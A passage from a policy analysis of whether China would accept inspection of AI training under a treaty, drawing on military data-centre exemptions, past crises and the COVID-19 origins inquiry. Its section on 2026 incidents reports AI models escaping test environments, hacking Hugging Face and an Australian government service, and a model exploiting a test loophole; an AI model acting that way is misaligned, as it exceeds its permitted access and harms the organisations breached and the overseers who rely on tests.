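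Even under managed access, inspectors would learn that the site had a protected room and how large it was. If banks and hospitals could also rent such rooms, finding one would reveal less about the PLA. But China would then need a national limit on protected chips. Fifty rooms of this size would hold 100,000 chips, and developers could reach the cap in 29 days if they were able to spread the training across all of them.

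This method works only because the cap is high. Under the 10²⁴ limit in the draft treaty, the 2,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in two weeks, so inspectors would have to find out what the chips were computing. The method also would not support a ban on dangerous hacking abilities, because a small cluster is enough to adapt an existing model for cyberattacks.

### The same problem in the United States

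Chinese negotiators could reply that the American military does the same thing. In 2022 the Pentagon awarded cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In 2025 it awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Even the term "nontraditional vendor", which McFaul and colleagues use for the PLA's newer suppliers, comes from a Pentagon advisory board that wanted more such companies to work for the American military. A Reuters investigation carried by The Jerusalem Post found that China's pursuit of battlefield AI mirrors American efforts.

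A Chinese developer would find it much harder to refuse the PLA than Anthropic found it to resist the Pentagon. Another difference is that American cloud companies run separate facilities for much of their classified work. This makes it easier to keep inspectors away from that work, but it also leaves more computing that inspectors cannot check.

The similarity between the two countries should make an agreement easier to negotiate. A rule that shields the PLA's room in a Chinese data centre from inspectors would also shield the Pentagon's room in an American one. Each government therefore has a reason to offer the other the protection it wants for itself, and neither could credibly demand full inspection.

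It would also make a weak agreement more likely, because both militaries would prefer a broad exemption. Nuclear safeguards leave out both countries' weapons sites, but a cap on training runs would lose much of its purpose if the two militaries could ignore it. Qi Haotian of Peking University, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, thinks neither country is willing to make unilateral concessions on military AI. Qi suggests that they might eventually share some of their practices for testing military systems. That would go further than the November understanding on keeping humans in military decisions, but it would not open data centres to inspectors.

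Before negotiating, each government could test how much sensitive information managed access would reveal. During the talks on the Chemical Weapons Convention, Britain held practice challenge inspections at its own military sites. China and the United States could each do the same at a domestic data centre that serves both civilian and military customers, using their own experts as inspectors, and see how much those experts learned about the military customers.

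## Whether a serious AI incident would change Beijing's position

China and the United States have little reason to rehearse inspections while nothing has gone badly wrong. Some analysts expect a serious AI accident or attack to give them one. Their argument has three steps:

1. An incident would convince leaders in both countries that frontier AI is dangerous and that they share the danger.
2. The leaders would then care more about safety than about secrecy.
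3. They would therefore accept checks that they now refuse.

Baker and colleagues think that a terrorist attack using AI, a near miss or an alarming experiment might create a consensus that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war, a view that is now disputed. They cite the aftermath of the Cuban missile crisis and of the September 2001 attacks as evidence that even rivals can cooperate deeply and fairly quickly against a threat of that size. Before the September summit, the Center for American Progress made a milder version of the argument, citing AI models that had escaped containment and hacked other organisations as a reason for the two countries to create more time for safety work. Other writers point to the binding treaties that followed Chernobyl within months.

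### What earlier crises produced

| Event | What governments agreed | Time taken | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | A hotline between Washington and Moscow | 8 months | None |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | A ban on nuclear tests, except underground | 9 months | None |
| Chernobyl accident, April 1986 | Conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and helping after them | 5 months | None |
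| September 2001 attacks | A Security Council order to all states to act against the financing of terrorism | 17 days | None, but a committee reviews national reports |
| Discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, 1991 | A model Additional Protocol, giving the IAEA wider access | 6 years | Yes |

These cases are much better evidence that a crisis can produce quick agreement than that it can produce inspection. During the Cuban missile crisis, Moscow agreed to let United Nations inspectors check that the missiles were leaving Cuba, but Fidel Castro refused to let the inspectors in. Soviet crews instead uncovered the missiles on the decks of departing ships so that American aircraft could photograph them.

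Inspection was also an obstacle to banning all nuclear tests. As Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*, Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year by early 1963, and Washington wanted seven. The two sides had other disagreements as well, and the treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests, which instruments could not always distinguish from earthquakes. American and Soviet inspectors did not begin visiting each other's missile bases until 1988.

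China called the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty a fraud that protected the existing powers' nuclear monopoly, and exploded its first bomb in October 1964. If an AI emergency led to a deal while Beijing still considered itself behind, it might similarly reject the deal and continue developing its own systems.

The Soviet Union did not admit the Chernobyl accident until two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Governments could then quickly write two conventions on nuclear accidents because the IAEA already had the experts and lawyers, and both Cold War blocs belonged to it. China signed both on the day they opened for signature. Together, they require countries to report accidents that could affect their neighbours, but not to admit inspectors.

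Chernobyl may have strengthened Mikhail Gorbachev's resolve to accept inspection, but it does not explain his original decision. He had offered on-site inspection in January 1986, three months before the accident. Supporters of the crisis argument could point to the Soviet agreements that came soon after it. In September 1986 the Soviet Union agreed to let foreign officers inspect military exercises on its territory, and the following year it accepted inspectors at missile bases.

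The September 2001 attacks led China to admit American customs officers to its ports. The officers began work in Shanghai in April 2005, three and a half years after the attacks, under a programme to stop terrorists from hiding weapons in shipping containers. They pick out suspicious containers bound for the United States, and Chinese officers inspect them. Beijing had a commercial reason to agree, since goods from ports outside the programme risked delays on arrival.

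Iraq is the only case in the table that led directly to more intrusive inspection. Governments were alarmed that it had hidden a weapons programme from inspectors who were already visiting its declared sites. The discovery of a secret training run might therefore do more for AI verification than an accident would, although governments would first have to agree to a rule against such runs.

### Whose model, and whose victims

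Beijing's reaction would depend on who built the model and who was harmed. If a Chinese AI agent cut off a province's electricity for a week and harmed nobody abroad, Beijing would probably investigate without foreigners. *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses Chernobyl as a warning that authoritarian governments can make accidents worse by mishandling them. An AI failure might leave nothing for foreign detectors to pick up, so China could keep it quiet for longer than the Soviet Union kept Chernobyl quiet.

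An AI accident in China could lead to a tough government investigation and strict testing by Chinese inspectors. After a high-speed train crash killed 40 people near Wenzhou in 2011, workers buried part of the wreckage and censors restricted reporting. Five months later, however, the government's own inquiry blamed faulty signalling equipment and held 54 officials responsible. Strict domestic testing of AI would help an arrangement in which each state inspects its own laboratories, but it would not bring in outside inspectors.

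If an American model harmed China, Beijing would want inspectors in American laboratories and would see little reason to admit any to its own. It might also refuse to believe the harm was accidental. When American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, Washington blamed an outdated map, sent an envoy to explain and paid compensation. Beijing rejected the explanation and suspended arms control talks. Full access to an AI developer's records could make a true explanation more convincing, but Washington would probably grant it only in exchange for similar access in China.

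Washington might also dispute that an American company owed China an explanation. When Beijing warned of security risks in Claude Code in July 2026, Anthropic replied that it had never authorised anyone in China to use the tool (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*).

If a terrorist group used an open Chinese model to attack several countries, Beijing would have more reason to cooperate. Chinese officials already worry about misuse by non-state actors, and they could offer police help and new controls without exposing a laboratory to outsiders. They would face pressure to go further if foreign customers stopped trusting Chinese models. In 2008, American regulators linked contaminated heparin, a blood thinner made with Chinese ingredients, to dozens of deaths. Chinese officials disputed the cause, but that November the US Food and Drug Administration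 opened an office in Beijing, and its staff inspect factories that export to the United States. Beijing later delayed visas for additional inspectors.

After a serious incident, China might let outsiders test models intended for export. But these tests would not cover models that stayed inside a laboratory, and no inspector could recall weights that a developer had already published. An incident might also speed up AI development. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how laboratories could respond to an AI-assisted biological attack by asking for freedom to build better defences. Chinese developers could make the same case to Beijing.

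Beijing's response would be hardest to predict if nobody could trace the incident. Suppose payment systems failed across Asia, and investigators suspected an AI agent but could not identify the model. Each government would want to see the others' records before showing its own. But inspection could also help Beijing clear itself. If secure devices had recorded what ran in a Chinese laboratory, an inspector could confirm that the laboratory's computers had not launched the attack. This would not clear the whole country, because the attackers might have used an undeclared data centre or run a Chinese open model abroad. China would get even this limited benefit only if it had installed the devices before the incident.

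### The incidents of 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026. The model had found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that was 16 years old, and had escaped from a restricted test environment. Anthropic offered it only to selected companies for defensive work. According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, Chinese technology media mostly believed Anthropic's description, and one outlet defended the decision to withhold the model.

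China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC worried more about China lacking access to Mythos. Companies with access could find and repair flaws in open-source software that Chinese banks, hospitals and energy companies also use, while Chinese firms would have to search for the same flaws without the model. This worry gives China a reason to build a similar model or ask for access, but only indirectly a reason to accept inspectors.

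On 21 July OpenAI admitted that some of its models had left a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that about 700 OpenAI agents took part. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their models had also entered other organisations' systems during tests. EconoTimes reported that, according to OpenAI, one of its models had entered restricted parts of an Australian government statistics service in June, though OpenAI had no evidence that the model accessed individual patients' records. An American model had therefore already intruded on a foreign government's systems, although Australia is a US ally.

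Chinese reactions varied. On 9 August, Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026) quoted Western experts who suspected the companies of advertising their own products. But it also took the danger seriously, reporting British tests of seven models in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test 17 times and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol twice. It called for stronger safety regulation but did not suggest that countries inspect each other's laboratories.

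Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University saw a case for cooperation, noting that an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai had helped contain the agents at Hugging Face. Xiao proposed a modest remedy of emergency contact points between government agencies, which could later develop into a fuller system of crisis communication.

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to pose the risks that American companies were debating. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel those risks too, although he acknowledged the need for balance. Thorbecke (2026) quotes him in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* and points out that Chinese models already misbehave. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its test environment, according to the American company Frontier Security, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a paper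 warning that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy".

Officials in Beijing privately worried that Mythos could become a weapon against China, according to a report summarised in OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, publicly raised a related concern in the cyberspace regulator's journal on 13 September. He named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking abilities and warned of serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

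Chen put a different danger first, warning that hostile forces were using generative AI to fabricate political rumours and stir up confrontation (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). A Straits Times column, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), likewise describes people using AI to tear society apart as Beijing's more immediate fear. Chen's ministry would probably have a say in whether inspectors could enter a sensitive site. An official who fears foreign subversion as well as foreign hacking could become more alarmed about AI and less willing to let foreigners examine Chinese systems.

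### What followed, and how much it proves

The two governments agreed on the incident channel about two months after OpenAI's disclosure, but there is still no known agreement on inspection. As governments did after Chernobyl, they promised to tell each other about accidents, although their September promise is not legally binding.

The break-ins may have helped, but they were not the only cause. In May, after the announcement of Mythos but before OpenAI's disclosure, Trump and Xi had already agreed to hold an AI dialogue. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, told Lim and Kok that a notification system does not require strategic trust, only an acknowledgement of "shared vulnerabilities". The incidents of 2026 seem to have been enough for that acknowledgement. Leaders took the first step in the crisis argument, at least in part, but no Chinese official publicly took the second by offering to give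 up secrecy in exchange for safety. The state-linked account Yuyuantantian did call for outside audits in late August, but of American companies.

The events of 2026 only partly tested whether an incident would change Beijing's position, however, because the known break-ins caused little damage and most of the models and victims were American. An incident that killed thousands of people in both countries could change priorities where these did not. Earlier crises suggest that Beijing would then quickly agree to warnings, emergency help and action against terrorists, but that inspection would take years or need a further incentive, such as market access.

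### Suspicion, blame and missing tools

A crisis can also make cooperation harder. Xiao warns that a government with little time or information might retaliate for an accident. Lim and Kok note that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade. Thorbecke reports that Beijing declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon. If Beijing will not take calls during a crisis, it is unlikely to admit inspectors then.

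Being blamed for an incident would give Beijing another reason to refuse verification. In November 2026 Britain's cybersecurity agency reportedly predicted that China was "highly likely" to use AI frequently for hacking by 2028. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning accused Britain of using cyberattacks as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI and said this would damage mutual trust, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026). She also called for new international rules on AI and cybersecurity under the United Nations. Beijing objected this strongly to a forecast, and after a real disaster it could see a request for access as an attempt to prove its guilt, as in the dispute over the origins of COVID-19.

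Even a government willing to accept verification would need a workable method to agree to, and many of the technical tools are not ready. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that simpler methods would be enough, because inspectors who worked on site, questioned employees and examined equipment could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide.

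That may be true of declared sites, but simple methods also take time to organise. After governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, a commission spent four years preparing for inspections, which included training inspectors and agreeing on equipment. Daley recommends that governments and companies test AI monitoring methods jointly before treaty positions harden. Experts on the nuclear test ban did such work for two decades, which Daley considers far too slow for AI. Daley also warns that governments restrict access because they fear espionage, and that the other side then demands more access because it is uncertain. A crisis would probably intensify both reactions.

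Investigators would also need the evidence to still exist when they arrived. EconoTimes reported on the Australian intrusion in mid-November, about five months after it happened. If a data centre erased its monitoring records after 90 days to protect secrets, inspectors who arrived that late would find none from the day of the incident. Negotiators could require operators to keep sealed records for longer, but China would then have to trust the seals for that whole period.

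Aviation shows how rules agreed in advance can get foreign investigators into China after a disaster. International rules let the country that built an aircraft take part in investigating its crash. When a China Eastern Airlines Boeing 737 crashed in March 2022, killing 132 people, American investigators arrived within two weeks, and a laboratory in Washington helped recover data from the flight recorders. But China kept control of the inquiry, and three years later it had still not published a final report.

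A similar rule for AI could let a country send investigators when its citizens suffered serious harm or one of its companies had built the model. It would demand more than the aviation rule, because an aircraft's wreckage lies where it crashed, while the best evidence about an AI model may be in a laboratory in another country. If a Chinese model caused a disaster in the United States, American investigators would need to see records in China. Beijing would find that easier to accept if it had agreed beforehand which records they could see, and if Chinese investigators had the same right after an American failure.

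## What the COVID-19 origins inquiry shows

When COVID-19 broke out in Wuhan in December 2019, no existing agreement gave foreign investigators any right to investigate there. The International Health Regulations, which bind China and nearly every other country, require a government to report a health emergency that might spread abroad within 24 hours of assessing it, and to answer questions about it from the World Health Organization (WHO). The WHO can offer to help investigate on site. If the government declines, the WHO may tell other countries what it knows, but it cannot send anyone in. The regulations use the word "verification" for part of this process, but it means only that the government itself confirms the facts.

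Outsiders therefore needed Beijing's consent at every step. Beijing accepted a joint study with agreed terms and Chinese co-authors, but it refused to let the WHO audit its laboratories and has not handed over all the raw records the WHO's experts asked for.

### Agreed terms and a joint team

Australia's foreign minister, Marise Payne, called for an independent international inquiry on 19 April 2020. Prime Minister Scott Morrison then suggested that health investigators needed powers like those of weapons inspectors.

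The resolution that governments adopted a month later gave nobody such powers. The World Health Assembly's *COVID-19 response* (2020) asked the WHO's director-general to work with countries to find the virus's animal source, including through "scientific and collaborative field missions". Its separate request for an impartial and independent evaluation covered the international response that the WHO had coordinated, not events in Wuhan. More than 130 countries co-sponsored the text (Payne and Hunt, 2020, *World Health Assembly resolution on COVID-19*), and China joined the consensus. Xi had told the assembly the day before that China would support a review of the global response once the virus was under control.

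China and the WHO then negotiated terms of reference, dated 31 July 2020 (WHO, 2020). The first phase would be short studies in Wuhan of the earliest patients, the Huanan seafood market, and the animals and goods sold there. Longer studies would follow in a second phase, possibly in other countries. The terms excluded no hypothesis about the origin. They listed laboratory workers among the groups whose stored blood might be worth testing, but included no study of a laboratory. Both China and the WHO had to agree on the final members of the team.

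The WHO sent China a list of ten foreign experts in September, and China replied two weeks later that it had no objection. In early January 2021, after some of the experts had already set out, the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, complained that China had not finished approving their entry. The experts arrived on 14 January, almost eight months after the resolution.

The joint study team described in WHO (2021) had 17 Chinese and 17 international members, all with equal status, and one head from each side. The team worked for 28 days, but the international members spent the first 14 in quarantine. Because of health rules, the two sides planned and agreed on all visits and interviews in advance. The team visited the Huanan market 13 months after the authorities had closed and disinfected it. On 3 February, it visited the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studies coronaviruses.

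### Summaries instead of raw records

Much of the team's work was reviewing what Chinese researchers had already done. For example, staff at 233 health institutions in Wuhan had searched 76,253 records of respiratory illness from October and November 2019 for unnoticed cases of COVID-19. They found 92 possible cases, and further tests and clinical review ruled out all of them. Checking this result independently would have required access to the records the staff had rejected as well as the 92 they had kept.

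The best-known dispute was about data on the 174 confirmed patients who fell ill in December 2019. Dominic Dwyer, the team's Australian member, told Reuters that the team had asked for the raw data on these patients and received only a summary. Peter Ben Embarek, the WHO scientist who led the international side, said in WHO's *Press briefing by the international team* (2021) that the team had seen a great deal of data but had trouble getting the raw records in some areas. He blamed privacy laws, which he said would cause the same problem in most countries, and the work of extracting files from hundreds of clinics. He expected to solve the problem in the second phase.

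Liang Wannian, who led the Chinese side, denied that China had withheld anything. He said Chinese law did not allow the visitors to copy or photograph some of the data, but the two sides had looked at the databases together in Wuhan. Foreign Minister Wang Yi later said the experts had gone everywhere and met everyone they wanted to, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Wang and Dwyer may both be right, since Wang was describing access to places and people, while Dwyer was describing access to records.

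On the day the report came out, 14 other governments, including those of the United States and Britain, regretted the lack of access to "complete, original data and samples" (quoted in Axios' *WHO chief*, 2021).

The report also ranked four ways the virus might have reached people, and called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". Ben Embarek acknowledged at the briefing that the team had not audited any laboratory and had relied on long discussions with staff and managers. Tedros said he did not believe this assessment had been "extensive enough", Hong Kong Free Press' *Covid-19* (2021) reported.

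The team had reached its conclusions by consensus, which Ben Embarek presented as a strength. But in August 2021 he told Danish television that his Chinese colleagues had resisted mentioning the laboratory hypothesis at all, and had agreed to include it only if the report did not recommend specific studies to pursue it. On his account, equal status had given the host country a veto over the team's recommendations.

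### The refusal of laboratory audits

In July 2021 Tedros proposed a second phase with five areas of work, including "audits of relevant laboratories and research institutions" in the area of the first known human cases, according to Inquirer's *China says WHO plan to audit labs in Covid origins probe 'arrogant'* (2021). On 22 July Zeng Yixin, deputy head of China's National Health Commission, said that China could not accept the plan. He was "rather taken aback" that it returned to the laboratory hypothesis, according to Moritsugu's *China won't accept WHO's second phase plan to study COVID-19 origins* (2021).

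Foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian set out China's terms the same day, in a briefing published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021). He said that investigators should not repeat work that had reached a clear conclusion, that member states should fully discuss the plan before work began, and that the search for early cases should extend to many countries. Zhao also called for a thorough WHO investigation of Fort Detrick, an American military research centre. He did not say that China would open its own laboratories if the United States opened Fort Detrick.

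Chinese officials could fairly object on procedural grounds that the WHO was asking for something new. Under the terms of reference, the international team was to plan the second phase from the results of the first, and the joint report had not recommended laboratory audits. But the same terms did not exclude any hypothesis, and Beijing did not publicly offer a narrower audit in place of the one it rejected.

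Beijing did not object to an audit as long as no foreigners took part. In *Covid-19 Prevention, Control and Origins Tracing* (April 2025), China's State Council Information Office listed a "laboratory audit" among the follow-up work that China had carried out itself. The office said that Chinese scientists had shared their progress through reports to the WHO and journal papers.

### What the WHO was still missing in 2025

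The WHO's expert group on new pathogens, SAGO, studied the origins of COVID-19 for more than three years. Its report, *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), found that most of the published scientific evidence supported an origin in animals, but that the group could not confirm or rule out a laboratory accident without more information. The report lists the data that the group knew or believed existed but had not received. The table compares this missing data with what China had provided.

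| Subject | What China accepted or supplied | What the WHO asked for and did not get |
|---|---|---|
| Early patients | Joint analysis of 174 cases | Full raw records |
| Virus samples from patients | Some early genetic sequences, the first in January 2020 | More than 500 further sequences |
| Markets | A visit, a map of the stalls and test results | Details of where the animals came from and how researchers sampled them |
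| Laboratories | A visit, presentations and an audit by China itself | An outside audit, staff health records and safety documents |

China did carry out some of the recommended research. Its scientists tested 43,850 samples collected from Wuhan blood donors between September and December 2019 and reported finding no antibodies to the virus. The joint team had recommended that foreign laboratories take part in such tests.

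Some raw genetic data from the Huanan market became public almost by accident in early 2023, when Chinese scientists briefly uploaded it to an international database and foreign researchers noticed and downloaded it. The samples were three years old by then. Tedros said that without full access to China's information "you cannot say this or that", according to Cyprus Mail's *China holds the key to understanding COVID origins* (2023).

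SAGO also asked Germany and the United States for information, mainly the data behind their governments' own reports, and did not receive everything it requested. The WHO nevertheless singled out China in its announcement, saying that Beijing had shared none of the three kinds of information requested: the sequences, the details about market animals and the laboratory records (WHO, 2025).

By the end of the inquiry, three of SAGO's scientists, from China, Russia and Cambodia, had asked the group not to list them as authors, and a fourth member had resigned. Two months earlier, Beijing had declared that the study of the virus's origins in China was over. *China releases white paper on Covid-19 prevention, control and origins tracing* (2025), from China's National Health Commission, says the next investigation should take place in the United States.

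Little had changed by 2026. In *COVID's origins*, published in Nature, 23 of SAGO's original 27 members wrote that the pandemic's origins could not be known with certainty until their requests were met or more data became available. Their term had ended in October 2025, and the WHO was looking for new members.

### Trade measures against Australia

China retaliated against Australia for its part in starting the inquiry. A week after Payne's call, the Chinese ambassador in Canberra suggested that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian wine and beef. On 12 May 2020 China suspended imports from four Australian abattoirs, and on 18 May, the day before the World Health Assembly adopted its resolution, it announced tariffs of about 80 per cent on Australian barley. Later that year it also obstructed imports of Australian wine, coal, timber and lobsters.

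Beijing gave other reasons, such as faulty labels on meat and unfairly low prices for barley. The barley case had begun in 2018, and the two governments were already quarrelling over Australia's ban on Huawei equipment in its 5G networks. But in November 2020 the Chinese embassy gave Australian journalists a list of 14 grievances that included the call for an inquiry. China lifted the barley tariffs in 2023 and the wine tariffs in 2024, after relations improved under a new Australian government.

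More than 130 countries co-sponsored the resolution, and most suffered nothing similar. Australia seems to have stood out because it had demanded an inquiry early and publicly, and because China had other complaints against it. If an AI agreement required a council to approve inspections, a country that sells much of its produce to China might abstain instead of voting to send inspectors there. The United States would be harder to intimidate, but under a rule like the one in the nuclear test ban treaty, it would need dozens of other governments to vote with it.

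### Why SARS went differently

SARS, an earlier coronavirus disease, appeared in the southern province of Guangdong in November 2002. Chinese officials hid its extent for months, and a WHO team in Beijing had to wait until April 2003 for permission to visit the province. Then Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, revealed that Beijing hospitals were treating far more SARS patients than the government admitted. On 20 April the leadership dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing, and the official number of cases in the city rose from 37 to 339. After that, WHO experts travelled widely in China, and some joined Chinese scientists in Guangdong to look for the animal source.

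China even accepted outside help with a laboratory accident. In spring 2004, two researchers at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS at work. The outbreak infected nine people and killed one. The government acknowledged the accident, WHO experts took part in the investigation at the institute, and the head of China's disease control agency resigned. The case shows that China has not always closed its laboratories to foreign investigators, though it has no bearing on where COVID-19 came from.

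China faced a much smaller threat of blame over SARS in 2003 than over COVID-19. SARS killed fewer than 800 people worldwide, while the WHO estimates that COVID-19 killed at least 20 million. American politicians demanded compensation from China over COVID-19, and in March 2025 a US federal court awarded the state of Missouri more than $24 billion on the grounds that China had hoarded protective equipment. A government facing claims on that scale has a reason to withhold records even if it believes they would clear it.

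Relations with the United States were also far better then. The two governments were working together against terrorism and on North Korea's nuclear programme. But during the May 2020 assembly, Trump sent Tedros a letter accusing the WHO of an "alarming" dependence on China and threatening to leave the organisation, according to the O'Neill Institute's *The 73rd World Health Assembly and COVID-19*. A year later, Joe Biden gave American intelligence agencies 90 days to report on the virus's origin. China rejected the laboratory audits during those 90 days, when its officials could expect the agencies to learn anything the auditors found.

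China's domestic politics had changed too. Hu Jintao had led the party for only five months when he dismissed the two officials in 2003, so he could present himself as correcting the mistakes of others. Xi had been in power for seven years when COVID-19 appeared, and he said publicly that he had personally directed the response since early January 2020. The party again dismissed senior officials, this time in Wuhan and Hubei province, but an outside inquiry might have traced mistakes to leaders above them. By 2021 official accounts described the response as a national victory, and an inquiry could only have undermined that claim.

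China also had more to gain by cooperating in 2003 than in 2021. In 2003 the WHO was advising travellers to avoid Beijing, and it withdrew the advice in June once it was satisfied with the city's figures and controls. In July 2021 China had few cases, and the WHO had nothing comparable to offer in return for an audit.

Two cases are too few to establish which of these differences mattered most. But it is hard to attribute the 2021 refusal to a fixed Chinese attitude, since the same party had behaved differently 17 years earlier.

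### Fault-finding and agreed checks

An inquiry into fault examines one country after the damage is done, and may lead to blame or demands for compensation. Under agreed verification, each side accepts the same checks so that it can check the other, and the checks begin before anyone has been accused. Most findings are routine confirmations that a declaration was correct.

China's refusal of a WHO audit in Wuhan in 2021 is weak evidence that it would reject routine inspection of declared data centres. China has accepted hundreds of treaty inspections of its chemical plants. The WHO audit would have given it no access to other countries' laboratories, and nobody offered China an audit of Chinese and American virus laboratories under the same rules.

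The legal position would also be different under an AI treaty. China had no obligation to admit inspectors when it turned down the second phase, so it broke none. If it refused an inspection required by an AI treaty, it would be in breach, and the United States could stop complying in return. Governments have still not given health investigators a right of entry. The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025 with China's support, does not include one. China is not the only country that objects to outside investigators. In July 2025 the United States rejected amendments to the International Health Regulations as a threat to its sovereignty.

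The COVID-19 case is a better guide to what would happen after an AI disaster if the two countries had not agreed on a procedure beforehand. Suppose an agent built on an unreleased Chinese model shut down hospital computers in several countries. If Beijing behaved as it did over Wuhan, it might agree after some months to a joint panel with Chinese members. The panel would visit the company, hear presentations and see charts summarising what the agent had done. Beijing would probably resist handing over the full logs or letting outsiders audit the company's safety procedures, saying that Chinese experts had already audited them.

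Such summaries would be of little use to an AI inspector, who would need the underlying records. But some of the obstacles in Wuhan may have practical solutions. If Liang's account is right, Chinese officials objected more to foreigners taking sensitive data away than to their seeing it. The sealed computers proposed for checking training runs would address that objection, because the logs would stay in China. They would not help if the authorities wanted to prevent any examination of the records.

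Even a treaty with routine checks could lead to a dispute like the one over Wuhan. If inspectors found that a data centre had used far more electricity than its declared work required, their next visit would be to find out whether China was at fault. China would have the same reasons to refuse as in 2021, and might again accuse the investigators of acting for political reasons and demand an investigation of the United States. A challenge inspection would carry this risk from the start.

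The case does not show why Beijing refused the audits. A government with something to hide would have rejected them, but so might one that feared unfair blame or resented being singled out for examination. If China turned inspectors away from a data centre, Washington would likewise have to decide how to respond without knowing whether a forbidden model was inside.
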